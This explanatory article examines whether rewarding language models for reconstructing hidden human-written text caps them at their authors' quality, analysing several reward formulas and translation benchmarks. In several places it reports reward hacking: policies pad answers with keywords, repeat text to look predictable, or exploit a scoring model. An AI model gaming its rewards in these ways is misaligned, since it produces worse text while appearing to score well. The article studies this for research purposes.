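# The imitation-ceiling argument against rewarding reconstruction of human-written text

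## How reconstruction rewards work and what the argument against them says

Language models write text by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and drawing from the likelier ones. One way to train a model is to hide part of a text that a person wrote, have the model supply the missing part, and reward it according to how well its attempt recovers the original. The imitation-ceiling argument against this method is that the reward can at best teach a model to write what the original authors wrote, so their quality sets a limit, the imitation ceiling, on the model's.

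Developers turned to this method because many kinds of writing, such as essays, stories and advice, have no correct answer that software can check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the final answer or run the code. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, call the correctness of a story ill-defined and say that large labelled collections of story continuations are hard to gather. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, give the example of a reply to a harmful request, which no single check can cover because it should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative.

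Finished texts, however, are abundant. *Escaping the Verifier* lists financial analysis and creative writing among the tasks that lack a simple checker but have plenty of expert examples. Hiding the end of such an example makes the visible part a question and the hidden part its answer, so nobody has to label anything. The hidden human-written passage is the *reference*, which the trainer uses to score the model's attempt. A *reconstruction reward* rises as the model's output matches the reference more closely or makes the reference more predictable. The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

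### One training step

Suppose someone writes an essay arguing that a city should charge cars for entering its centre. Most of the essay presents traffic figures. Near the end, the author raises the objection that the charge falls hardest on poor commuters. In the last paragraph, the author answers it by proposing to spend the money on buses from the outer districts. The trainer removes that last paragraph.

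The policy receives everything before the cut and an instruction to continue. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the instruction is to reason step by step and then put the prediction between two markers, so that the scoring program can find it. (Li and colleagues hide one sentence at a time, at the end of a passage or in its middle, but a longer gap works the same way.) The policy first writes a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Here the trace might list several possible replies to the objection: exempt low earners, spend the revenue on public transport, or deny that poor commuters drive at all. The policy then writes the paragraph itself. Because the policy samples its tokens at random, the same prompt yields a different ending each time, and the trainer collects a group of these endings. Li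 and colleagues collect eight, as do Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), whose policy predicts only the next token of a text.

Suppose two of the eight endings propose better buses and score 1, while the other six score 0. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of the two successful attempts, including their reasoning, become a little more probable in that context and the tokens of the other six a little less. If all eight attempts had failed or all eight had succeeded, every difference would be zero and the scores would not change the model. Each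 step changes the model very little, but over thousands of texts it shifts towards whatever ways of reasoning tend to end in a recovered passage.

### How the attempt gets its score

The simplest rule is exact match. Dong and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the prediction reproduces the next characters of the text and 0 otherwise. This works for a single word but not for a paragraph, because two writers with the same conclusion will almost never put it in the same words.

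Similarity scores give partial credit. BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that two texts share, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of their meaning. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports that such scores agree poorly with human preferences on long texts, though BERTScore does better than counting words. This weakness also appears in training. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded a small model for its BLEU score, it averaged 23.8 on five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, compared with 26.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts. The model averaged 31.1 with a more selective reward, which checks for key terms of the reference in the right order and for features such as length and formatting. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the references, so the experiment helps compare scores but provides little evidence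 about the value of human authors.

A third approach rewards an attempt for how much it helps a model predict the reference, regardless of the attempt's wording. In Gurung and Lapata's work, the policy writes a plan for the next chapter of a novel. A frozen generator, a copy of the model that training leaves unchanged, then computes the probability of the real chapter with and without the plan. The more the plan raises that probability, the higher the reward. In the road-pricing case, a trace that settles on buses would make the author's last paragraph more probable. Gurung and Lapata state their assumption that raising the probability of the real chapter will also improve the chapters the generator writes. The ceiling argument challenges this assumption.

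Finally, a language model can judge the attempt against the reference. In Li and colleagues, the judge gives 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the opening of the hidden text, whatever the wording, and 0 otherwise. In *R2-Write* (2026), the judge gives 1 when it finds the model's text better than the reference, 0.5 when it finds them equal and 0 when it finds the reference better. This second reward uses a reference but does not reward reconstruction. The ceiling argument does not apply to it in the same form, because the top score goes to texts judged better than the reference. *Writing-RL* (2025) describes a different problem with this kind of reward, which is that against weak references the policy soon wins almost every comparison and stops improving.

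The judge needs a reference partly because of reward hacking, in which a policy finds texts that score well without being good. In *Echo-N1* (2025), hacking began after about 3,000 training samples when a scoring model rated replies on their own, and after about 4,000 when it rated them against a fixed reference, so the reference delayed hacking but did not prevent it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a second problem, that off-the-shelf judges systematically give expert human writing too little credit compared with fluent model prose, so a policy trained on their scores would learn to write worse. A human reference at least ties the score to something a competent writer produced.

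### The difference from pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, also trains the model to predict human text. At each position, it directly raises the probability of the human-written token that comes next. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on a smaller set of chosen examples. Neither stage uses a reward or has the model generate its own text.

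A reconstruction reward uses the human text only to compute the score. Training makes the policy's own writing more probable, including a reasoning trace that no author wrote. Li and colleagues hope that such traces can uncover the thinking behind a text, which the text itself leaves out. Gurung and Lapata had a more immediate reason to avoid plain fine-tuning: on their small collection of novels, it quickly led to overfitting, where the model fits the training books too closely to do well on new ones.

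Rewarding the likelihood of the reference differs a good deal from pretraining in its mechanics, but less in its aim. The reward and the pretraining objective both rise with the probability the model gives to the same human sentences, so a critic of imitation can fairly regard the reward as an indirect form of imitation.

### The argument and its three versions

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

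1. A reconstruction reward is highest when the policy's output matches the reference, or makes the reference as predictable as possible.
2. Training moves the policy towards the outputs with the highest reward.
3. A reference is as good as its author made it and no better.
4. Therefore a policy that has trained successfully on such a reward writes no better than the authors of its references.

The idea that the model can never become more capable than the human authors conflates three claims. The *reward claim* is that the reward is highest for the reference text. The *output claim* is that the trained model writes no better than the authors. The *ability claim* is that the model acquires no ability the authors lacked.

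The road-pricing essay shows how the reward and output claims can be true without the ability claim following. Suppose one of the six failed endings was better than the author's because it proposed an exemption for low earners and showed from the essay's own figures that the exemption would cost the city little. A judge that looks only for sameness of meaning gives this ending 0, and training makes it less probable. The reward claim is true in this case, and this is a real drawback of the method. If the same thing happens across many texts, the policy may come to write the author's kind of ending even where it could have written a better one, and then the output claim is true as well. The ability claim still does not follow, because the policy did produce the better ending. Training made such endings rarer on prompts of this kind, but that does not establish whether the model can still write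 one for a user who asks for the strongest possible reply.

Getting from the reward claim to the ability claim takes at least two more premises. The first is that recovering a passage takes no skill beyond what its author used in writing it. This seems doubtful, because the author knew what the last paragraph was going to say, while the policy has to work it out from the earlier ones. The second is that any skill the policy gains this way is useful only for recovering more passages. The argument is also ambiguous about whether "the authors" means each author individually or all of them together. A policy that learns to finish essays on road pricing and on soil chemistry has a wider range than either author, but not wider than the two combined.

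Even the output claim depends on more than where the reward is highest. It also assumes that training gets close to that maximum and that people later ask the model for the same sort of thing it was rewarded for. A policy that falls short of the maximum will usually write worse than its references, but not always, because an attempt that differs from the author's text can be better than it.

### Who has argued for the limit

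The best-known recent statement of the argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level, but write that "this approach in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in a wide range of fields. One reason they give is that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system had already been used or soon would be. Another is that new theorems and technologies lie outside anything people have yet written down.

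A later passage is more relevant to reconstruction rewards. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that learns to imitate human thought, or even just to match human experts' answers, may inherit the experts' mistakes. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago through Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same, with rewards based on measured consequences such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels.

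Silver and Sutton's essay applies the phrase "impenetrable ceiling" to a different reward, in which a human expert rates an agent's action without seeing its results. The agent then cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. A reconstruction reward has no such rater, so the phrase does not directly apply, but the reasoning is similar because the author's text also fixes in advance what counts as good. Silver and Sutton doubt imitation "in isolation", meaning as the whole of training, which still allows it as one stage. Their own example of success, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver has since gone further in practice. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's account, describes his new company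 as training agents with no pretraining and no human data.

Sutton made a related complaint to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He said language models have no ground truth because they don't make predictions about what will happen next that could then be corrected by what does happen. Patel replied that one can ask a model what a user is likely to say. Hidden text partly answers Sutton's complaint, since it gives the policy something to predict and a fact to check the prediction against. But that fact is only what a person wrote, so a policy that correctly predicts a bad argument gets full reward.

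The most direct attack on reference-based rewards comes from image captioning. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, treat a caption as a set of facts about a picture. A reward for resembling the reference caption is highest when the policy states exactly what that caption states, including any object it wrongly reports. "The policy's quality ceiling is therefore the reference's own quality," they write, and they call this limit the "imitation ceiling". Here they infer the output claim, which concerns the captions a trained model produces, from the reward claim. The ability claim would need a separate argument. Lu and colleagues also show that a reference need not act as a limit when there is something else to check against. Their judge consults the picture and overrules the reference where the two conflict. A model trained this way, with reference captions it had written itself before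 training, raised its average on one captioning benchmark from 77.9 to 81.5. This remedy is hard to apply to essays, because they have no picture to check against.

The same argument appears in discussions of fine-tuning. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve mathematical word problems better than fine-tuning on human-written reasoning does. Wei compares this to personal experience, in which copying successful people did not lead to surpassing them because they were relying on strengths that Wei lacked. If that is right, an imitator may not even reach the ceiling set by the people it copies.

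*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) considers the view that fine-tuning can only copy what its examples already contain. It accepts this view where the examples are narrow or poor, but rejects it as a general claim. The training objective does not depend on where the examples came from, so a developer can apply it to ordinary human answers, to solutions found by a long computer search, or to the best few of many attempts, with different results. On this account, the limit comes from the texts rather than from imitation. Switching to human ratings would not remove the limit, because, as *Aligning Autoresearch* points out, raters who are not experts cannot certify expert work or anything beyond it.

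## Where each reconstruction reward has its maximum

The ceiling argument starts from the premise that a reconstruction reward is highest when the policy's output matches the reference. For one known reference, this is nearly true by definition. But the policy writes its attempt without seeing the reference, and most texts could have continued in more than one way, so the policy can only maximise its average reward. The scoring rule determines which output does that.

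Let p(y) be the probability that the author continues with the text y, and π(y) the probability that the policy does. If the author wrote the last paragraph afresh on many days, p(y) would be the share of days that produced y. The trainer has the paragraph from only one of those days. Suppose the road-pricing essay has four possible last paragraphs, each answering the objection that the charge falls hardest on poor commuters.

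| Ending | Answer to the objection | Author's probability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spend the revenue on buses from the outer districts, with routes and costs | 0.1 | 10 |
| B | Spend the revenue on buses from the outer districts | 0.5 | 7 |
| C | Deny that poor commuters drive at all | 0.4 | 3 |
| D | Exempt low earners, and show from the essay's figures that this costs little | 0 | 12 |

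The quality marks are what a careful editor might give. They are only for comparing the results, and none of the rewards below uses them.

### Log-likelihood

Here the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the author's actual paragraph, log π(y). Its average over everything the author might have written is

Σ p(y) log π(y).

Increasing π(y) raises the average at the rate p(y)/π(y). If this ratio differs between two endings, moving a little probability to the one with the higher ratio raises the average. At the maximum, the ratio is therefore the same for every ending, and it must be 1 because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The best policy matches the author's distribution exactly and produces the weak ending C four times in ten.

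With natural logarithms, copying p gets an average reward of about −0.94. A policy that gives a tenth of its probability to D and divides the rest among A, B and C in the author's proportions gets about −1.05. A policy that always writes B gets minus infinity, because it gives no probability to other paragraphs that the author sometimes writes. Copying p gives an average quality of 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.7, the same as the author's average.

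Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the true probabilities earn the highest average score. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) show in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a model earns the highest average score on whole texts by matching the true probability of each next token, so pretraining has the same maximum. They also train models with two other strictly proper rules, the Brier score and the spherical score. These penalise errors differently but also have their maximum at p, so switching between strictly proper rules gives the policy no reason to write D.

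Where the maximum lies depends on whose probability the reward measures. Suppose the trainer had a good estimate of p and rewarded the policy's own attempt a by log p(a). Always writing B would then earn −0.69, the maximum, while copying p would earn only −0.94. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) reports a case of this in vision models choosing among answers, some of which combine several options. When the reward was the log of an answer's target probability, the models gave merged answers that lacked the correct option 3.7 to 5.2 times the combined probability of their parts. The paper's remedy is to subtract log π(a) from the reward, so that an answer earns less the more often the model already gives it, which moves the maximum back to the target distribution.

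Rewarding predictability can do more damage with longer texts, where repetition can make a text far more predictable than anything people normally write. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment that gave responses a bonus for being likely under a fixed model. The responses became more likely, but their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and their rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

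When the policy writes a reasoning trace z first, its log-likelihood reward becomes log π(y | z), the log-probability of the author's paragraph given that trace. The policy writes z without knowing y, so the earlier derivation applies to each trace separately, and the expected reward is highest when the policy's probabilities after the trace equal p. Suppose a policy instead picks A, B or C in its trace as often as the author does, then gives 0.9 to the chosen ending and 0.05 to each of the other two. Over many attempts it writes A, B and C 13.5%, 47.5% and 39% of the time, close to the author's frequencies. Yet its average reward is −1.78, because it often gives the author's actual ending a probability of only 0.05.

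Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, give the general result that the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average probability, and that the two are equal when every trace makes the reference equally likely. They narrow the gap by averaging the probabilities from several traces before taking the logarithm. With enough traces, the policy in the example would earn about −0.95, almost the maximum. The simple version of the reward, by contrast, favours traces that estimate how likely each ending is over traces that commit to one. If the policy writes no trace, its training step becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

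### Exact match

With 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the average reward is

Σ π(y) p(y),

which is a weighted average of the author's probabilities, with weights that the policy chooses. No weighted average can exceed its largest term, so the best policy puts all its weight on the author's most probable text. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same maximum for any policy whose reward for a text is the text's probability under a fixed distribution. In the example, always writing B earns 0.5, copying p earns 0.42, and always writing D earns nothing.

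The policy's average quality is now 7, above the author's 5.7, because it never writes C, which the author often does. It also never writes A, the author's best work. Whether the policy's average exceeds the author's depends on how often the author writes each option and how good each one is. If the author wrote C half the time and B four times in ten, the policy with the highest reward would always write C, for a quality of 3, while copying the author would yield 5.3. A later section considers when the most probable text cancels individual errors.

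A reward of π(y), without the logarithm, has the same average as exact match. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with the log-probability reward, which tests whether removing the logarithm has the effect the formulas predict. They trained a small Llama model with each reward on mathematics problems with short reference answers. When the trained models took the most likely token at each step, they did about equally well, with 43.3% correct after the log-probability reward and 44.2% after the plain probability reward. When the models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the scores were 34.7% and 41.4%.

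Each of these problems has one reference answer, so the uncertainty comes from the policy, which often can't work out the answer. The logarithm rewards the policy for giving every plausible answer some probability, so sampling produces wrong answers fairly often. Without the logarithm, the policy earns more by concentrating probability on the answer it considers most likely. Perplexity, which is lower when the correct answers get more probability, was 2.2 with the logarithm and 7.1 without it. This is consistent with the policy becoming overconfident when the logarithm is removed.

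For long texts, the exact-match maximum has little practical importance, because almost every attempt gets a reward close to zero and training can't reach it. On mathematical proofs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the plain probability reward left the Llama model's perplexity at its starting value of 3.62, while the log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04.

Trainers therefore loosen the match, for instance by asking a judge whether the attempt has the same meaning as the reference. The average reward is then highest for attempts that express the most probable meaning. A and B both propose buses, so if the judge treats them as equivalent, each earns 0.6 on average and C earns 0.4. This reward no longer pushes the policy away from A, but it doesn't favour A over B either.

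### Similarity

If the reward is the similarity s(a, y) between an attempt a and the reference y, then always writing a gives an average reward of Σ p(y) s(a, y), where p(y) is the probability that the author would write y. The average reward is therefore highest for the text that is most similar, on average, to what the author might have written.

Researchers already use this rule, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, usually to choose among texts written by a trained model. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) tested it in machine translation as an alternative to choosing the single most probable translation. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) describes the ideal version, which averages the similarity score over the texts people would write. Exact match is the limiting case, in which near misses get no credit. With that score, the rule becomes a majority vote,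 as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out.

Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to C, and D has a similarity of 0.3 to all three. B then earns 0.66, A 0.58, C 0.52 and D 0.30. A fifth ending, E, proposes the buses and then remarks that poor commuters don't drive anyway. The author would never write E, because its two halves undercut each other. But if E has a similarity of 0.7 to each of A, B and C, it earns 0.70, the highest reward of the five.

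*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the chosen text as the medoid, meaning the most central member of a set. When the set contains only texts that someone has written, a compromise such as E can't be chosen. A policy in training isn't limited to such texts, so a similarity reward can have its maximum at a text that the author would never write. This text may be worse than the author's usual work. It could also be better, if D happened to be the central one, but the reward would favour it for being central.

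A small change in the formula can move the maximum. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) turns both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and measures their similarity, s, as the cosine of the angle between them. The reward is 0 when s is at or below a threshold τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) when it is above. With τ at 0.75, E earns nothing. B is again the best ending, with 0.52, because it still earns a little on days when the author writes A. Raising the threshold brings the reward closer to exact match.

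### Key points

Jiang and colleagues, whose selective reward did better than BLEU in the previous section's comparison, score only parts of the reference. In their method, which they call a reward chain, a language model reads the question and lists the key points an answer must address. It then picks out keywords of one or two words from the reference for each key point. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference on average.

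A key point's keywords form one sequence in the reference and another in the attempt. The key point's score is the length of the longest common subsequence of the two (the most keywords that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed), divided by the length of the longer sequence. The content reward is the mean score over all key points. If there are several references, each key point takes its best score among them. The style reward comes from short programs that check features such as length, headings and number of paragraphs. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

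A text gets the full content reward if it contains the right keywords in the right order and repeats them as often as the reference does. Many texts meet this condition. Say the keywords from A and B are "revenue", "buses" and "outer districts". A and B earn 0.6 each and C earns 0.4. D earns nothing as it stands, but it would also earn 0.6 if it opened with the remark that the revenue might pay for buses from the outer districts and then explained why an exemption would be cheaper. A pointless paragraph with the three keywords in it would earn 0.6 too.

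Again, another ending scores higher than all of these. If E contains the keywords of both B and C, it scores 1 whichever paragraph the author wrote, since words outside the reference's list don't lower the score. Only the style checks, above all the one on length, limit how many possible answers a policy can fit into one text. Jiang and colleagues ran into a cruder form of this problem. When they replaced the ordered matching with a plain count of matched keywords, the policy wrote very long answers to include more of them. Its average on the five open-ended benchmarks was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method and 18.1 with no content reward.

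The key-point reward therefore limits quality differently from exact match. The policy can write something better than the reference around the same keywords without losing reward, but it earns no extra reward for doing so.

### Plans scored by a frozen generator

In Gurung and Lapata's method, where a frozen generator g scores the policy's plan z, the reward depends on the improvement

I = [1 − PPL(y | x, z) / PPL(y | x)] × 100,

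where x is the story so far, y is the real next chapter and PPL is the generator's perplexity per token. An improvement of 2 means that the plan lowers the perplexity of the real chapter by 2%. *RLP* (2025) uses the logarithm of a similar ratio, for one token at a time, with one trained network that both writes the reasoning and makes the prediction. In both formulas, the baseline without a plan or trace is the same whatever the policy writes, so for a given reference it doesn't affect which plan or trace is best.

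In the logarithmic form, a plan's expected reward is Σ p(y) log g(y | z), apart from the baseline. This is the log-likelihood formula again, except that the policy can only choose among the distributions the generator can produce from a plan. The best plan is the one that makes the generator's distribution closest to p.

Gurung and Lapata give a plan a reward of 0 if the improvement is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 if it is between 1% and 2%, and 1 if it is higher. If a plan to spend the revenue on buses makes A and B at least 2% more predictable and C less predictable, it earns 0.6 on average. A plan to mention either buses or the claim that poor commuters don't drive could make all three endings at least 2% more predictable and earn 1. A plan for the exemption would help only with D, so it would earn nothing, because the author never writes D.

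This formula can still give some reward to vague plans that make many different continuations slightly more likely. The incentive to write such plans was weaker in the experiments because the story information given to the policy included a synopsis of the next chapter, averaging 7.4% of the chapter's length.

Even with a perfect plan, the generator still has to write the text. If it can't make routes and costs convincing, a plan for ending A will produce something well short of quality 10, and more training on plans won't change that. In Gurung and Lapata's first trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to the models' chapters, which were written by a small generator with at most seven billion parameters. Those trials don't separate the effect of the plans from that of the generator, and a stronger generator might do much better with the same plans.

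### The claim that the formulas prove

None of these formulas includes a text's quality, so changing D's quality from 12 to 0 or 1,200 would not move any maximum. Quality affects the reward only indirectly, through the author's tendency to write good endings more often than bad ones. This establishes the reward claim in the sense that a reconstruction reward gives the policy no reason to prefer a text because it is better than any the author would write.

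A policy that maximises log-likelihood or exact match never writes D, so the best text it can produce is the author's best, A, with quality 10. The similarity and key-point rewards can be higher for an ending outside the author's range, but only because it resembles the reference or contains the right keywords. A reward that also measured quality could have its maximum at a text better than the reference. A later section covers such combined rewards.

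Even at the maximum, a policy can write better than its author does on average. At the exact-match maximum, the policy averages 7 and its author 5.7. The output claim holds for exact match and log-likelihood only in a weaker form, that the policy never exceeds the author's best.

### Training short of the maximum

No language model reaches these maxima, and how it falls short affects what it writes. The log, Brier and spherical scores all have their maximum at p, so the choice among them would make no difference if training got there. But Shao and colleagues found that replacing the log score with one of the others substantially improved the text generated by their models, including those with seven and thirteen billion parameters. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning that raises either the probability or the log-probability of the same reference tokens.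 Using the probability produced a closer fit to the training texts when the model was already good at the task, while using the log-probability produced a closer fit when the model was poor at it.

The policy's starting point also matters. Suppose it begins by writing C 70% of the time and A, B and D 10% each, and the trainer rewards exact match. B earns 0.5 and C earns 0.4, against an average reward of 0.34. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training pushes each outcome by its margin over the average multiplied by its current probability, which is 0.042 for C and 0.016 for B. The policy therefore at first moves further towards C, the worst of the four endings, although the maximum is at B.

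Many trainers also add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from the initial model, and this changes where the maximum is. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(R/β), where R is the text's average reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation. For the policy that starts at 70% C, a β of 0.1 puts the best mixture at about 72% C and 28% B, with D down from 10% to 0.2%. At 0.001, the strength that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used on mathematics problems, nearly all the probability would go to B. The claim about the reward therefore still nearly holds under a weak penalty, but a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the initial model, whether that model is good or bad.

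### Other prompts and other abilities

One network learns from all the references, and each prompt has its own p. The road-pricing author never writes D, but someone writing an essay on water charges may well exempt poor households and work out the cost. Training on that essay rewards the policy for doing so and updates the weights it also uses for road pricing. So the maximum for one prompt doesn't determine what the model writes when a user asks for the strongest reply to an objection.

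Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence that training on one kind of text can affect performance on another. After training on open-ended tasks alone, their three-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.1 to 49.8. The references may not explain all of this gain. On a separate test with mathematics problems, the key-point reward raised the same starting model from 54.0 to 60.6, but random rewards raised it to 59.7. Much of the improvement may have come from practice at answering in the expected format, or from skills the model already had.

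The A to D example also shows that a policy with a lower average score can produce a better ending. A policy that copies p averages only 5.7, but in ten attempts it has a 65% chance of writing A at least once, and a user who can recognise the best ending can keep it. A policy at the exact-match maximum averages 7 but would write B all ten times.

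## Whether models have already reached the level of their references

If a policy writes much worse than its references, moving towards them will improve it, so the ceiling makes no practical difference. The ceiling argument matters more as the policy approaches the level of its references, and how close current models are depends on the field.

Translation offers the most evidence. The source text determines what a translation must convey, so graders can mark errors in human and machine versions in the same way.

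### A model that outscored the translations it imitated

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) argued in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* that fine-tuning translation models on human translations "inherently caps model performance at the quality level of the training data". They then checked the quality of such data, using human translations from FLORES-200, which has 2,009 sentences for each language pair, as references. GPT-4 and the smaller ALMA-13B translated the same sentences between English and five other languages: Chinese, Czech, German, Icelandic and Russian.

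Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored the translations. Both are neural networks that predict human ratings. In this study they took only the source sentence and a translation as input, so they could score the human reference like any other translation. The table gives the share of sentences on which each model scored higher than the reference.

| Direction | Model | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
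|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | ALMA-13B | 73% | 60% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| Out of English | ALMA-13B | 42% | 35% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model trained to imitate human text can't surpass it. ALMA-13B learned to translate by fine-tuning on human translations, including part of FLORES-200. Yet its translations into English averaged 88.3 on KIWI-XXL, while the references averaged 85.3. Either the metric scores the references too low, or a model can surpass the texts it learns to imitate.

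There is some reason to doubt the metric for translation into English. Translators made FLORES-200 by putting English sentences into other languages, so in this direction the "reference" is the original sentence and the "source" is a translation of it. Xu and colleagues give "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference, because it doesn't spell out CEP, Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. GPT-4 wrote that Martelly had been selected for the council for the fifth time, which is what the Chinese sentence says. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the original meant that this was the fifth such council under him. The Chinese translator had misread the English, and GPT-4 faithfully translated the mistake. A metric that receives only the Chinese sentence cannot detect this. The results for translation out of English, where the references are translations,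 are therefore the fairer comparison, and there the models outscored the reference on between a third and a half of the sentences.

Xu and colleagues' remedy was to stop treating the human version as the target. For each source sentence they took three translations: the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA-13B's. They averaged the two metrics' scores, kept the highest-scoring translation as the preferred one, y₁, and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, y₀, and discarded the third. Training then minimised

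−log σ(β log π(y₁) − β log π(y₀)) − log π(y₁),

where π is again the model's probability, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the model makes the preferred translation more probable relative to the rejected one. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred translation. A human reference could end up in either role, depending on its score.

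With about 22,000 sentence pairs, this method raised ALMA-13B's average KIWI-XXL score from 82.7 to 85.7 for translation out of English on the test sets of an annual competition. The human references there averaged 83.5 and GPT-4 averaged 83.8. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred translations lowered ALMA-13B's average slightly, to 82.4, so better examples to imitate did not help by themselves in this direction. For translation into English, plain fine-tuning raised the average slightly, from 81.5 to 82.0, and the full method raised it to 82.4.

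Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the training data and grade the outcome, which could have inflated the gains. They tested for this by choosing the data with one metric and grading with the other, and the scores still rose. They also had four bilingual speakers rate the model's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 before training to 5.16 after. The speakers did not rate the references, so the evidence that the model surpassed the references comes only from the metrics.

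### What human graders found

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual translation competition in which people grade the human reference alongside the systems' translations. In its most detailed form of grading, professional translators mark the type and severity of every error. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these results. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it came second from Japanese into Chinese and eighth from English into Spanish, while two German references came sixth and ninth.

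The graders found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair. That share does not reliably show whether machines do better than the reference. In 2022, the graders found errors in 86% of the English-to-Chinese reference passages, yet the reference still ranked first.

The organisers chose harder texts for 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human references reached the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat the reference in ten. Some of the average grades, out of 100, were:

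| Translation | Human reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Different people graded each pair, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. Even so, the reference is clearly ahead in some languages and clearly behind in others. Likely causes are the model's command of each language and the quality of the reference. Several agencies supplied the reference translations, and Kocmi and colleagues note that these did not get the editing that published literary or sworn legal translations do. A system that beats the Russian references may still translate worse than the best Russian translators.

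The grades are also noisy. When several graders scored the same passages, their scores correlated at only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports low agreement among both human graders and language models. Averaging over hundreds of passages makes system rankings more reliable than any single score, but a training reward has to score single outputs.

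Automatic metrics are also less reliable for judging systems trained on them. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 2025 entrant, was trained with XCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards. It came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human graders placed it much lower in several. They gave its translations into Icelandic 63.2, well below both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human reference. Xu and colleagues' model was also trained on metric scores, so the metrics may overstate its lead over the references.

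The strongest systems still mistranslate some short sentences. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 examples from contributors, who supplied a correct translation of each and rules that any good translation must satisfy. An example qualified only if at least eight of ten systems broke a rule. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", which the leading models translated into Czech with a feminine word for nurses. On a sample of 317 examples, fluent speakers gave the human translations an average score of 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0. When the graders also saw the rules, the human translations averaged 90.8 and Gemini's 68.1.

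All six language models used as general judges scored Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human translations. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a judge can miss a mistake for the same reason that a model makes it. Their results show that a language-model judge can rank translations in the wrong order. Because they selected examples on which models fail, the results do not show how often the human version is better in ordinary use.

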